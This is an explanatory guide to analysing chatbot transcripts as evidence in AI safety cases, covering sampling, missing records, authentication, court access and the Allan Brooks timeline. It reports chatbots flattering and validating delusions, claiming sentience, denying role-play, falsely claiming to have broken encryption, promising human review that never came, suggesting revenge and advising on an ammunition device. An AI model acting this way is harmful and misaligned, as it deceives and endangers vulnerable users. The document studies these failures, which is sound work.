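# Analysing harmful chatbot transcripts as safety evidence

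## What a harmful transcript is and what it can be asked

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI. Their side counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT in the saved messages, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI responded that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that a "full reading of his chat history" shows ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

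A transcript, or log, is the saved record of the messages between a user and a chatbot, and it often spans many separate conversations. A message is one text by one party, and a turn is a user message with the chatbot's reply. When a long exchange ends in delusion, self-harm or violence, the transcript is often the best record of what the model did. Since 2025, journalists, researchers and lawyers have used such transcripts as evidence about the safety of AI models. A transcript is called harmful because of how the case ended, whether or not the conversation contributed to that ending.

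### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on a great deal of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member now at Georgetown University, compares this to improvised theatre, in which the chatbot adds to the scene already under way. Her comparison appears in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation from August 2025.

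All the text that the model has in front of it when it writes a reply is its context. The product assembles this from several sources each time the user presses send. First comes the system prompt, the operator's instructions, which the user usually cannot see. Then there may be memory, a product feature that carries information from earlier conversations into a new one. After that come the earlier messages of the current conversation and, last, the new message. In symbols, the reply at turn *t* is a random draw from

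P(rₜ | s, m, u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, …, uₜ)

where *s* is the system prompt, *m* the memory, and the *u*'s and *r*'s are the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. A transcript normally contains the *u*'s and *r*'s. It seldom contains *s*, and *m* is often missing too, so an analyst sees what the model wrote without seeing everything it was responding to.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and in a long conversation material that no longer fits drops out. The original ChatGPT could process 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026, *"AI Psychosis" in Context*), while some recent models take more than a million. So a reader can't assume that a model had message 3 available when it wrote message 900. Memory can also bring in text from outside the conversation, so that, as Toner put it, "when you start a fresh chat,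 it's actually not fresh." OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that works across chats in February 2025 and switched it on by default.

The software picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model gives, and this matters when a transcript is used as evidence. Suppose a user asks whether he is onto something, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 as the first word, "Possibly" 0.2 and "No" 0.1. (The numbers are invented.) About one reply in ten then starts with "No", and the rest of that reply follows from its first word. Operators can adjust the spread with a setting called the temperature, *T*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while 0.5 raises "Yes" from 70% to about 91%. At any ordinary setting above zero, the same input can give different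 replies.

A single bad reply is weak evidence of how often the model would produce one. If a behaviour has a 5% chance of appearing in each reply, and the replies are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 replies is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A single good reply is also weak evidence, because a model that fails on a message 30% of the time will pass a single test on it 70% of the time.

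### Why long conversations matter

The replies within one conversation are not independent, because each reply becomes part of the input to the next. If the model writes at turn 10 that the user's theory is revolutionary, that sentence is in the context at turn 11, and a continuation that fits it becomes more likely. Nicholls and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which a language model adapts its output to patterns in the preceding text. The model keeps no separate record of which earlier statements were mistakes. Nicholls and colleagues also inserted a dialogue that another model had written into the contexts of five models. Nothing in the format marked the replies as another model's, and each of the five continued as if they were its own.

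*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the size of the effect of conversation length. The researchers took stretches of up to 20 messages from various points in the logs of users who had experienced delusions, and had a range of older and newer models reply to each user message. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, rising to 41.1% when the context included 350 more of the preceding messages. To check whether earlier bad replies could explain such changes, the researchers controlled for how often the behaviour had already appeared in the chatbot's messages. An additional 100 messages was still associated with about 4 percentage points more delusional content and about 6 points more talk of a bond with the user, but with no clear change in sycophancy or active help with harm. Length therefore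 seems to affect some behaviours, though not all, in ways that earlier bad replies don't explain.

Long conversations also don't affect every model the same way. In the experiment by Nicholls and colleagues, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to get worse as the delusional history grew longer, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly. All five received the same history, a 116-turn dialogue between an OpenAI model and a researcher playing a troubled user. A different history might divide the models differently, but the result shows that long conversations don't inevitably go bad.

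That experiment is a controlled evaluation, a test in which the researcher sets the inputs to compare models or conditions on equal terms. Each model answered the same prompts after none of the dialogue, after its first 50 turns and after all 116, so the researchers could attribute a difference between two sets of replies to the model or to the amount of history. A transcript from real life has no such comparison, because it records one user with one product and only one random sample of the replies the product could have given.

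Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user regardless of the facts. It comes partly from training in which people rate the model's replies, since, as Toner says, users tend to like hearing that they are great. Open praise is easy to spot. Nicholls and colleagues describe a less obvious kind of sycophancy, in which the model mirrors the user's view of the world. Either kind can occur without the other, so an analyst who searches a log for compliments can miss a chatbot that gives none but accepts every premise.

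A delusional spiral is a conversation in which user and chatbot reinforce a false belief over many messages. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes a pattern in which the user presents a grandiose or paranoid idea, the model encourages it and sometimes helps build on it, and things escalate without the pushback that a friend or therapist would offer. Nicholls and colleagues think the term "AI psychosis", which is common in the press, overstates the clinical picture, because most of the reported cases involve delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thought of a psychotic illness.

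### Who analyses transcripts

Journalists use transcripts to find out what happened. The New York Times reporters asked Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, for his entire ChatGPT history. He had come to believe he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery, and they wanted to understand how a chatbot can lead an ordinarily rational person to believe such a thing. One accurately reported case is enough for that purpose, and the reporters can check the log with the people in it.

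Researchers ask which behaviours recur, and in which models. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm and checked every message for the same set of behaviours. They acknowledge that people who come forward with a harmful experience do not represent chatbot users in general.

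Litigators, of whom there are now many, want to establish who is answerable. In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate lawsuits over ChatGPT, and the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists twelve. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue there that the product was defective, and they blame features including persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy and round-the-clock availability. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen more complaints filed on two days in October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states' main charge, by contrast, is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about how safe its products were.

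Families also read the logs, often before any lawyer does. Charbel Habib is among those suing over the death of a child, his 15-year-old son Mathias. He said the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. A count like this can point to a theme worth following, but an analyst would still need to know who used the words first and what the rest of those sessions was about.

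### Five claims

People cite transcripts in support of claims that differ greatly in how much they require. From easiest to hardest, they are:

1. **The model did this at least once.** One user in the Stanford logs believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people there. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then, if he still wanted to, take revenge with her beside him, Moore and colleagues report. A single genuine message establishes the claim, given enough of the surrounding text to show that the two were not writing fiction.

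2. **The model does this repeatedly in such contexts.** In the same logs there were 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of those cases. This is a rate, and a rate needs a denominator: all the occasions on which the model could have done the thing. The 1,275 mentions of suicide in the Raine case have none, and neither do OpenAI's 100-odd directions to seek help. A rate from the logs of people who came to harm is also a rate for those people only.

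3. **Another or newer model would do the same.** Someone has to run the other model to find out. Most of the conversations in *DelusionEval* came from GPT-4o. Given the same histories, GPT-5.4 showed the delusional behaviours that Moore and colleagues were looking for, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be conscious, in 15.6% of the replies they scored, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 64.1%.

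4. **A particular feature of the model or product explains it.** Suppose the claim is that memory across chats makes ChatGPT more likely to sustain a delusion. Toner suspects something of the sort, and reports of delusional chats did increase at about the time the feature arrived, as the article in DT Next notes. But in April 2025, two months after the feature, OpenAI also released an update so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. To separate the two, one would have to run the same conversations with memory on and off and leave everything else alone.

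5. **The conversation caused the harm.** The Raine family's complaint calls Adam's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", in the words that Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes. OpenAI points to messages in which he described recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he ever used ChatGPT. Both sides could be quoting accurately. The disagreement is over what would have happened to him without these conversations, or with different replies, and no message in the log records that.

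The claims are ordered by difficulty, but a later claim can be true even if an earlier one is false. A conversation may have caused a death even if no other model would have behaved the same way. A model may also behave badly in thousands of logs without its users coming to harm. Which claims an analyst needs to establish depends on the question. The attorneys general, who say that OpenAI misdescribed its product, could probably support much of their case with claims 1 and 2. A family suing over a death has to establish claim 5, and also claim 4 if it argues that the design was defective. The Stanford researchers report correlations between kinds of message and the length of the conversation that followed, but say that the causal links to actual harm still need to be studied.

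## Obtaining the record and finding what is missing

To show that a model did something even once, an analyst needs a genuine message and enough of the text around it, which can be hard to get. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate says that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was monitoring him. Fortune (2025) reported that the publicly available chats contain no specific discussion of killing either of them, and the estate says that OpenAI has declined to provide the full history. Such a discussion may never have happened, or it may be in the part that outsiders haven't seen. An analyst therefore has to find out where a transcript came from and who could have left something out.

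### Account exports

An export of the whole account is the fullest record a user can get without a lawyer. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, a ChatGPT user requests the export in the settings and waits up to seven days for an email or text message. The user then has 24 hours to download a ZIP file while signed in to the same account. The conversations come in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read, and OpenAI includes a viewer for searching them in a browser.

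*ChatGPT Export Format*, a developer's guide, lists other files that can help an investigator, such as the user's settings and model preferences, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings the user gave. Uploaded files are stored in separate folders, and the conversations refer to them by internal identifiers. If someone passes on only the conversation file, the reader may see the chatbot respond to a picture that wasn't included.

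The guide also notes that the export stores each conversation as a graph rather than a flat list, because a user can start a new branch by editing an earlier message or asking for a new reply. Suppose a user asks whether to stop taking his medication, gets a cautious answer, and presses the button for a new reply three times until the chatbot agrees with him. A printout of the last branch would show only the question and the bad reply. The graph would also show the three cautious replies and the user's repeated requests for a new one, which both matter for understanding how the model behaves.

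Users, or anyone else who has their phone, can delete conversations before exporting. Archiving a chat only removes it from the sidebar, according to OpenAI's *How to delete your account*, so a conversation that seems to be gone may still be in the account. The same page says that users can delete saved memories one by one or all at once, so a list of memories copied today may differ considerably from what the model had when it wrote a reply last year.

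### Screenshots, shared links and leaks

Whoever takes a screenshot decides where the exchange begins and ends. Screenshots are also easy to fake, because anyone can change the words on a page in a browser before capturing it. But a screenshot can preserve a warning banner, the model name at the top of the window, or a chat that the user later deleted, any of which may be missing from an export.

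A shared link leads to a copy of one conversation on the company's own site, which makes it harder to doctor, but the user still picks the conversation. The export lists the user's shared links with a conversation ID and title for each, according to OpenAI's *Data Export*, so an analyst who also has the export can find the shared conversation among the others and read what came before and after it.

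Journalists sometimes get chat transcripts from anonymous sources. In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. That autumn, *Mother Jones* published two articles on her reported conversations with ChatGPT. In one of them, the chatbot called an ammunition device she had made "super cute" and later advised her on improving it, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Even if the messages are genuine, readers can't tell how often the model refused her, because they don't know what, if anything, an anonymous source held back.

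### Donations to researchers

Moore and colleagues at Stanford relied mostly on volunteers. They ran an online survey from September 2025 to January 2026, in which people described their experience and could upload their logs, though every question was optional. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, which removed identifiers before the researchers saw the logs and passed on no demographic information. Only four of the 19 participants provided demographic information.

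The researchers then excluded eight logs in languages other than English, logs that were hard to parse, such as image files, and logs without signs of delusion. These choices are reasonable for a study of delusional conversations. But all 19 logs show delusional thinking because the researchers selected for it, so that result doesn't show how common such thinking is among people who report harm. The researchers also acknowledge that the logs did not always cover a participant's whole history with chatbots. Someone may have donated logs from a ChatGPT account but withheld or forgotten those from another product.

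### Devices, police files and court orders

When a user has died, the family's best chance of getting the record is often an unlocked phone or computer that is still signed in. They can read the history there and request an export, if they can also receive the email or text message with the link. It is better to request the export before typing anything into the account, because new messages add to the record and may change the chatbot's memory. Families may understandably hold back private or painful conversations, so an outside analyst should ask whether they have left any out.

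Police can seize devices and use legal process to obtain records from the company. The contents of the file depend on what they asked for. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, and she then opened another and carried on, CP24 reported. A request that named only one account would have missed the records from the other. State officials can also demand records. Florida's attorney general announced that he would subpoena OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

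A court can order the company to disclose logs even to someone who never used the account. In April 2026, Jane Doe applied to a California court for a temporary restraining order (*Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO*, 2026). She asked the court to make OpenAI preserve and produce the complete chat logs and account activity of a ChatGPT user who she says stalked her. Preservation comes first because no later order can recover a log that the company has already deleted.

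The largest disclosure so far has come from a copyright case. The New York Times and other publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and the court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversation logs with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), complaining that unless a higher judge intervened, it would have to provide the logs as soon as it had removed those details. The district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

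Part of the dispute was over who would search the logs. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) points out that if the company searches and hands over the results, the other side can't check that they are complete or try a different search. The problem would be at least as serious in a case about self-harm, because a search for "suicide" misses the user who writes about going to sleep for good, and Moore and colleagues warn that users may use many euphemisms. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers have since asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them.

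The sample of 20 million logs excluded temporary and deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, but some of those chats may still exist. OpenAI had been keeping temporary chats for 30 days until the court told it in May 2025 to start preserving them, as the programmer Simon Willison describes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) reports that this duty ended on 26 September 2025, after which OpenAI had to keep only the logs it had already set aside and those of certain selected accounts, and that the arrangement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. A temporary chat from Ohio in July 2025 may well survive on OpenAI's servers, but one from that November probably doesn't, unless another case required OpenAI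 to keep it.

### What the record usually lacks

Even a complete, unaltered export leaves out much of what shaped the conversation. The table lists the usual gaps. Export formats differ between companies and change over time, so an analyst should check each item against the exported files.

| Often missing | Why it matters | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator may have told the model to be affectionate or to play a character | The operator's records, or a published prompt from the same date |
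| Memory contents | An idea from an old chat can come up in a new one as if the model had thought of it independently | Earlier conversations; screenshots of the memory settings |
| Exact model version | One product name can cover several versions that behave differently | Details stored with each message; the company's release notes |
| Silent model changes | The chatbot's manner may change because of an update, not because of anything the user wrote | Other users' logs from the same dates |
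| Deleted and temporary chats | The worst exchange may be gone, or the one in which the model did well | The company's copies; later messages that refer to the chat |
| Moderation flags | They show what the company's systems noticed, and when | Disclosure in court |
| Images, files and voice | The reply may respond to something that isn't in the text, and a written version of speech loses the tone | Folders in the export; the user's device |

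Even basic information such as the model version can easily be missing from a transcript. In the Stanford logs, Moore and colleagues could not identify the model used by nine of their 19 participants. They attributed 81.0% of chats across the logs to GPT-4o and 11.8% to GPT-5, and say they don't have enough data to draw conclusions about differences between the two.

*DelusionEval*, the later study built on these logs, reports different figures for the same collection. It attributes 89.5% of the chatbot messages to GPT-4o and the other 10.5% to GPT-5. Those shares add up to 100%, so Moore and colleagues presumably excluded messages from unknown models. Of the excerpts they selected for testing, about 64% came from GPT-4o and 26% from unknown models. The figures could all be correct, because they describe different things (chats, messages and selected excerpts). But quoting one of them as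 GPT-4o's share of harmful conversations ignores the participants whose model nobody could identify.

If the model version is unknown, a transcript can still show that a chatbot encouraged violence, but it can't count for or against a particular model or help show that an update made things worse. Even a label such as "GPT-4o" may not identify the version. The short-lived sycophantic update of April 2025 was an update to GPT-4o, so two conversations a week apart could carry the same label and come from models that behaved quite differently. The dates of the messages are then the best evidence of which version the user had.

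Moderation flags can help show what the company knew, which the conversation alone can't. Jane Doe says OpenAI had flagged her alleged stalker for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account, Bloomberg Government reported. She also says the company failed to warn the people he had named in his chats. An export without flags would look the same whether OpenAI's systems had missed the danger or caught it. In the Raine case, the family alleges that OpenAI was able to flag messages for human review and stop dangerous conversations, according to Bloomberg Law, but the messages alone can't show whether it tried.

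### Checking that a transcript is genuine

A ChatGPT export includes a manifest, which lists each file and its size in bytes, according to *ChatGPT Export Format*. If someone has added a paragraph to a conversation, the file will no longer match its listed size. This check catches only careless changes. Replacing "Don't" with "Do it" leaves the size the same, since each takes five bytes with a plain apostrophe, and a forger who knows about the manifest can edit that too. The manifest also doesn't prove that the files came from OpenAI.

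The structure of the conversation is somewhat harder to fake. Each message links to the one before it, so removing a message leaves a broken link unless the forger repairs it. Timestamps should run in a plausible order and match any mention of the time of day in the messages. They often use universal time, which can mislead an analyst. For example, a message stamped 02:30 on 6 August was sent at 19:30 on 5 August in California. The format can also help to date an export. Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT* describes a single conversation file as of February 2026, while the other guide describes conversations split over several numbered files. If a file's format doesn't match its supposed date, that is a reason to ask why, but perhaps not to conclude that the file was forged, because companies change formats without notice.

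A stronger test is to get a second copy by another route. The user can sign in and request a new export while the analyst watches, or open a shared link to the same conversation. In a lawsuit, the analyst can use the company's own copy. If both sides have the whole log, an invented message would probably be discovered soon, and selective quotation is the greater danger.

Outside evidence can show whether the events in a log really happened. Moore and colleagues say that journalists had investigated some of the Stanford participants' cases before referring them to the researchers, and that this reporting matched the logs. They say that interviews with many of the participants also supported the logs. The interview study, *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026), is based on conversations with nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Participants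 often began by using the chatbot for practical tasks and moved on to emotional support or intensive collaboration. Some had acted on what came out of these exchanges, for instance by contacting outsiders or pursuing patents, and some described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships.

Records from outside the chat, such as a patent application or a bank statement, can confirm that a user acted on a belief, but not the wording of a particular reply. Interviews are also limited as a check on logs because the person interviewed usually supplied the log. Someone who deleted an embarrassing conversation may also leave it out of the interview. The interviews by Yang and colleagues are therefore good evidence that the Stanford participants were not making up their experiences, but much weaker evidence that their logs are complete.

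### Consent and anonymity

University researchers need approval from an ethics board before they collect transcripts like these, and the Stanford team had it. Consent is still complicated. One participant died by suicide, and family members supplied some of the logs. Users also described other people in detail, such as partners, colleagues and doctors, who never consented.

Researchers try to protect all of them by de-identifying transcripts, which means removing or replacing whatever could reveal who someone is. For *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues first ran the transcripts through Presidio, a program that detects identifiers such as names and phone numbers, and Faker, which generates made-up replacements. Eight members of the team then read the candidate excerpts and removed identifiers the software had missed.

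The second step is necessary because many identifying details don't look like identifiers. Consider an invented message: "Dana says I should talk to the other vet in town before I sell the lighthouse." Software will probably change "Dana" but may leave the rest as it is, and someone could quickly find a town with two vets, one of whom owns a lighthouse.

Longer excerpts make this worse, because small details can identify a user in combination. Suppose that each detail about a user, such as a job or an illness, is true of one person in 20, and that the details are independent. Five details together are then true of one person in 20⁵, or 3.2 million. In a country of 340 million, about 106 people would match, and a sixth detail would reduce that to about five. Reviewers are also more likely to miss an identifier in a longer excerpt. If they miss one in every 1,000 messages, the chance that they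 miss none is 98% for a 20-message excerpt but 69% for 370 messages.

*DelusionEval* mostly uses excerpts of up to 20 messages because Moore and colleagues judged that they could not reliably de-identify longer ones. They published the short excerpts and withheld the extended conversations, so other researchers can rerun the short test on the same data but not the test of longer histories. The Stanford team won't release the full logs either.

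### Disputes over access

A living user can export their account and use the file as they like. The law is less settled for everyone else. Two estates have sued over the Soelberg deaths. Suzanne Adams was a victim, and no one has said she took part in the chats. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) reports her estate's claim that OpenAI is refusing to give it the full logs. Her son was the user, and his estate stands in his place. It has its own case in federal court, and in April 2026 a judge refused OpenAI's request to dismiss that case in deference to the Adams suit, according to Hagens Berman, the law firm for the son's estate. The firm has already quoted some of his exchanges, so it has at least part of the record.

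Governments have been refused records too. When British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced that the province was suing OpenAI in California, she said the company would not share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

Once a log is part of a court file, the next dispute is whether the public may read it. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the federal court in California to keep the Tumbler Ridge chats sealed. CP24 and Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* both reported that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December 2026 and ordered the chats released on 8 December with narrow redactions. She found that OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's usual right of access.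 She considered sealing everything especially inappropriate because the press had already published so much of it.

OpenAI made several arguments for secrecy, CP24 reported. It pointed to the continuing police investigation, but neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. It cited British Columbia's privacy law, but Judge Corley replied that in more than a month no person or body from the province had claimed a privacy interest. It also relied on the US Stored Communications Act, which prohibits the disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley held that the company had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. That ruling could matter well beyond this case, although another court might hear a better argument and decide otherwise.

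The copyright judge had also given privacy limited weight. He reasoned that users give their words to OpenAI voluntarily, so their privacy interest is weaker than that of people whose phone calls are secretly recorded. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* lists three safeguards he relied on: the small size of the sample relative to the billions of logs OpenAI holds, the removal of identifying details, and an order restricting who outside the case could see the data. Because of that order, safety researchers can't use the sample.

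The public version of the Tumbler Ridge log will omit conversations containing "tactical advice and operational guidance" on explosives and other weapons, which the judge withheld at the plaintiffs' request. The two sides have 14 days to meet about filing those conversations under seal. There are good reasons not to publish bomb-making instructions, but anyone who uses the public log to count how often ChatGPT helped the shooter will miss some of the most serious instances and get too low a number. The judge refused a request to remove possible sexual content involving a minor, on the grounds that ChatGPT's replies to a user who said she was a minor are central to the case.

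OpenAI's own collection is much larger. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, the company had kept "tens of billions" of logs in the ordinary course of business, including those of people who came to no harm. OpenAI could use these logs to work out how often a behaviour occurs among all users. Moore and colleagues want AI companies to share anonymised records of harmful cases with independent researchers through secure repositories. They also ask for borderline cases, where the conversation looked worrying but no harm followed.

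## Reading a long transcript and building a timeline

Allan Brooks, the recruiter who believed he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery, gave The New York Times a full export of his ChatGPT conversations. He had written about 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million, and the transcript was over 3,000 pages long, according to the August 2025 investigation that DT Next reprinted. At 250 words a minute, reading it all would take about 73 hours.

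The Times reporters explain in a note at the end of the article that they chose a starting date, used AI systems to summarise each day and search for themes, and read hundreds of pages themselves. They sent relevant parts to experts and wrote code to check their statistics about the transcript. Even 900 pages would be less than a third of the transcript, so they depended on software to learn what most of it contained.

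### Fixing the period and the units

The reporters started at 6 May 2025, the day Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi. That is sensible, but it leaves out the years in which he came to trust the chatbot. He had asked it for recipes and for advice during his divorce, and once asked whether his dog would survive eating shepherd's pie. It would help an analyst to read some of those older chats for comparison. If ChatGPT was already praising his recipe questions in March, its praise in May may have had little to do with his mathematics.

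The end of the period is harder to date. The Times counts 21 days. The Toronto Life article *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) dates the collapse of the belief to 24 May, which makes 19 days. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who later read the log, says "nearly a month" in an article that the blog post *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) reproduces at length. The counts may differ because only some include the arguments and complaints that followed the collapse. An analyst who stopped at the collapse would miss some of ChatGPT's worst messages, in which it falsely promised Brooks that people at OpenAI would review his case.

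The Times also reports that Brooks spent 300 hours on the conversation, or about 14 hours a day. A log shows when someone sent each message, so to estimate hours, the analyst has to decide how long a gap between messages ends a session. If a user writes at 9:00, 9:20 and 10:30, a 30-minute limit gives 20 minutes of active time, and a two-hour limit gives 90. The Times's note doesn't give the rule behind the 300 hours, so that figure shouldn't be compared with hours from another study.

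Messages are easier to count, but people count them differently. The Times gives "more than 5,000 exchanges". If an exchange is a user message and its reply, Brooks wrote about 18 words at a time and ChatGPT about 200. If every message counts as an exchange, both averages double. The unit also affects rates. If a user sends 100 messages and 60 of the chatbot's 100 replies contain flattery, the rate is 60% of replies but only 30% of all messages.

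Mistakes about units can also make a study look much smaller than it was. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* described the Stanford study as covering 19 conversations, but Moore and colleagues studied 19 users, who had thousands of conversations in total.

### Summaries, searches and close reading

Brooks's log is about 1.5 million tokens long, assuming the usual ratio of tokens to words. Most models can't read that much at once, but many can read a single day of it, which averages about 70,000 tokens. Summarising each day is therefore a practical first step, and the summaries show the analyst roughly when each subject came up.

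Summaries also leave out details. "Brooks expressed doubts and ChatGPT reassured him" would be an accurate summary of many days in May, but it would omit that on 13 May he asked whether the chatbot was "stuck in some role-playing loop", which was a good guess, and that ChatGPT told him he was "deep in the woods of something real". Summaries can drop conditions as well. When Brooks first described his theory to Google's chatbot, Gemini, it replied that he would be a genius of almost unprecedented rank if the theory were viable, Milton reports. A summary that left out the "if" would turn this reply into an endorsement. A model summarising the log might also treat claims in it as fact, and write that Brooks broke an encryption standard when ChatGPT had only claimed that he did.

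As a safeguard, the analyst can have the model give a message number for every statement, so that a person can look it up. The analyst can also pick some days at random and read them in full. If the summaries of 6 of the 21 days leave out something important, reading five random days gives an 85% chance of including at least one of the six. If the check finds a serious omission, the analyst should read more days and write better instructions for the summaries.

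Searching by theme brings together passages from different days. The Times found that Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times and that ChatGPT reassured him each time. This is much stronger evidence than the 13 May exchange alone, because it covers every request the reporters found. The exact number depends on what counts as a request. For instance, Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was crazy, which isn't a question but invited an answer. ChatGPT admitted the truth on the last day, so the reporters must have left that argument out of the count.

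An analyst should also search for replies that don't fit their account of events. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed with the conversation and hadn't eaten that day, ChatGPT encouraged him to eat and confirmed his breakthroughs in the same response. Quoting only half of that response could make the chatbot look either caring or reckless.

Articles and lawsuits quote striking excerpts, so people tend to judge the whole log by them. Jared Moore of Stanford, who read the conversation for the Times, said the transcript was "never that disturbing", although the psychological harm was clear. Few people would guess that from the published quotations. Reading the longer passages around each excerpt helps, as does reading some pages that no search has picked out.

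The experts' judgments also depend on this selection. Helen Toner reviewed the transcript and identified a turning point on the first day. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist, read hundreds of pages of it and saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but Brooks's therapist, who had met him, did not think he had been psychotic. Analysts should record which pages each expert received, so that others can tell whether experts who disagree saw the same evidence.

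### The Brooks timeline

The timeline below separates the messages from events outside the chat. Most of the dates come from Milton, and those marked "about" are estimated from the order of events.

| Date (2025) | In the ChatGPT log | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Brooks asks about pi. Within 36 messages ChatGPT tells him he has "pierced the veil". Around midnight he asks if he sounds delusional, and it replies "Not even remotely crazy" | He sends screenshots to four friends, who are enthusiastic |
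| 8 May | ChatGPT tells him the theory is worth patenting and suggests applying it to cryptography | He pays for a subscription |
| 13 May | He asks whether it is role-playing, and it denies this | |
| 15 May | ChatGPT, which by now claims to have broken standard encryption, prepares warnings for him to send | He contacts the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and cryptography experts |
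| 17 May | ChatGPT writes that surveillance by a security agency is "now probable" | One expert replies. Brooks begins to look out for a black van |
| About 17 May | He passes on Gemini's praise, and ChatGPT agrees with it | Gemini has told him he would be a genius if the theory were viable |
| 18 May | He asks if it is self-aware, and it calls itself "the closest thing to sentience I've ever been" | |
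| About 23 May | ChatGPT claims to have decoded a radio signal from space | He contacts astronomers, and none of them answers |
| 24 May | ChatGPT defends the work, then admits that it was all fake | Gemini puts the chance that the discovery is real near zero. For half an hour Brooks carries each chatbot's replies to the other |

Putting dates on events exposes inconsistencies that are easy to miss in a narrative. Milton writes that Brooks began looking for aliens 18 days after his first question about pi. That would be 24 May, the same day he lost faith, which leaves no time for him to write to dozens of researchers and wait for answers. He probably started a little earlier.

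The two articles also disagree about when Brooks started on the first day. The Times reports that he asked about pi in the afternoon, eight hours before midnight, while in Milton's account he opened ChatGPT after putting his children to bed. Brooks may have misremembered, or someone may have mistaken universal time for local time, which is four hours behind in Ontario in May. The original log should show which account is correct.

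A more important difference is that the Times mentions only Brooks's second check with Gemini. It explains that Gemini recognised the delusion because it met the whole story at once, in a first message. But Gemini had been encouraging when Brooks approached it about a week earlier. By 24 May he had realised his first prompts were leading, and he described the theory as a neutral hypothetical instead. So the way he asked probably mattered, as well as the fresh start. The Gemini conversations were in a different account, so an analyst with only the ChatGPT export would see just the parts Brooks had pasted into ChatGPT.

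The column for outside events also holds a possible reason why Brooks began to doubt. He told Michigan Public (2026) that he had phoned people to warn them of a danger that didn't exist, and that he became less certain when nobody responded. ChatGPT told him that people weren't answering because his findings were too serious. Someone reading only the chat would see that explanation many times, but would need his email and LinkedIn accounts to find out how many people he had contacted.

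### Checking what the chatbot claimed

The reporters needed someone to check the mathematics, because praising the theory as revolutionary would be sycophantic only if the theory was not revolutionary. They asked Terence Tao of UCLA, whom many regard as the finest mathematician of his generation. Tao said a new way of thinking could solve cryptographic puzzles of this kind, but neither Brooks's formulas nor the programs ChatGPT had written to prove them convinced him. He said the text mixed precise technical terms with informal meanings of the same words.

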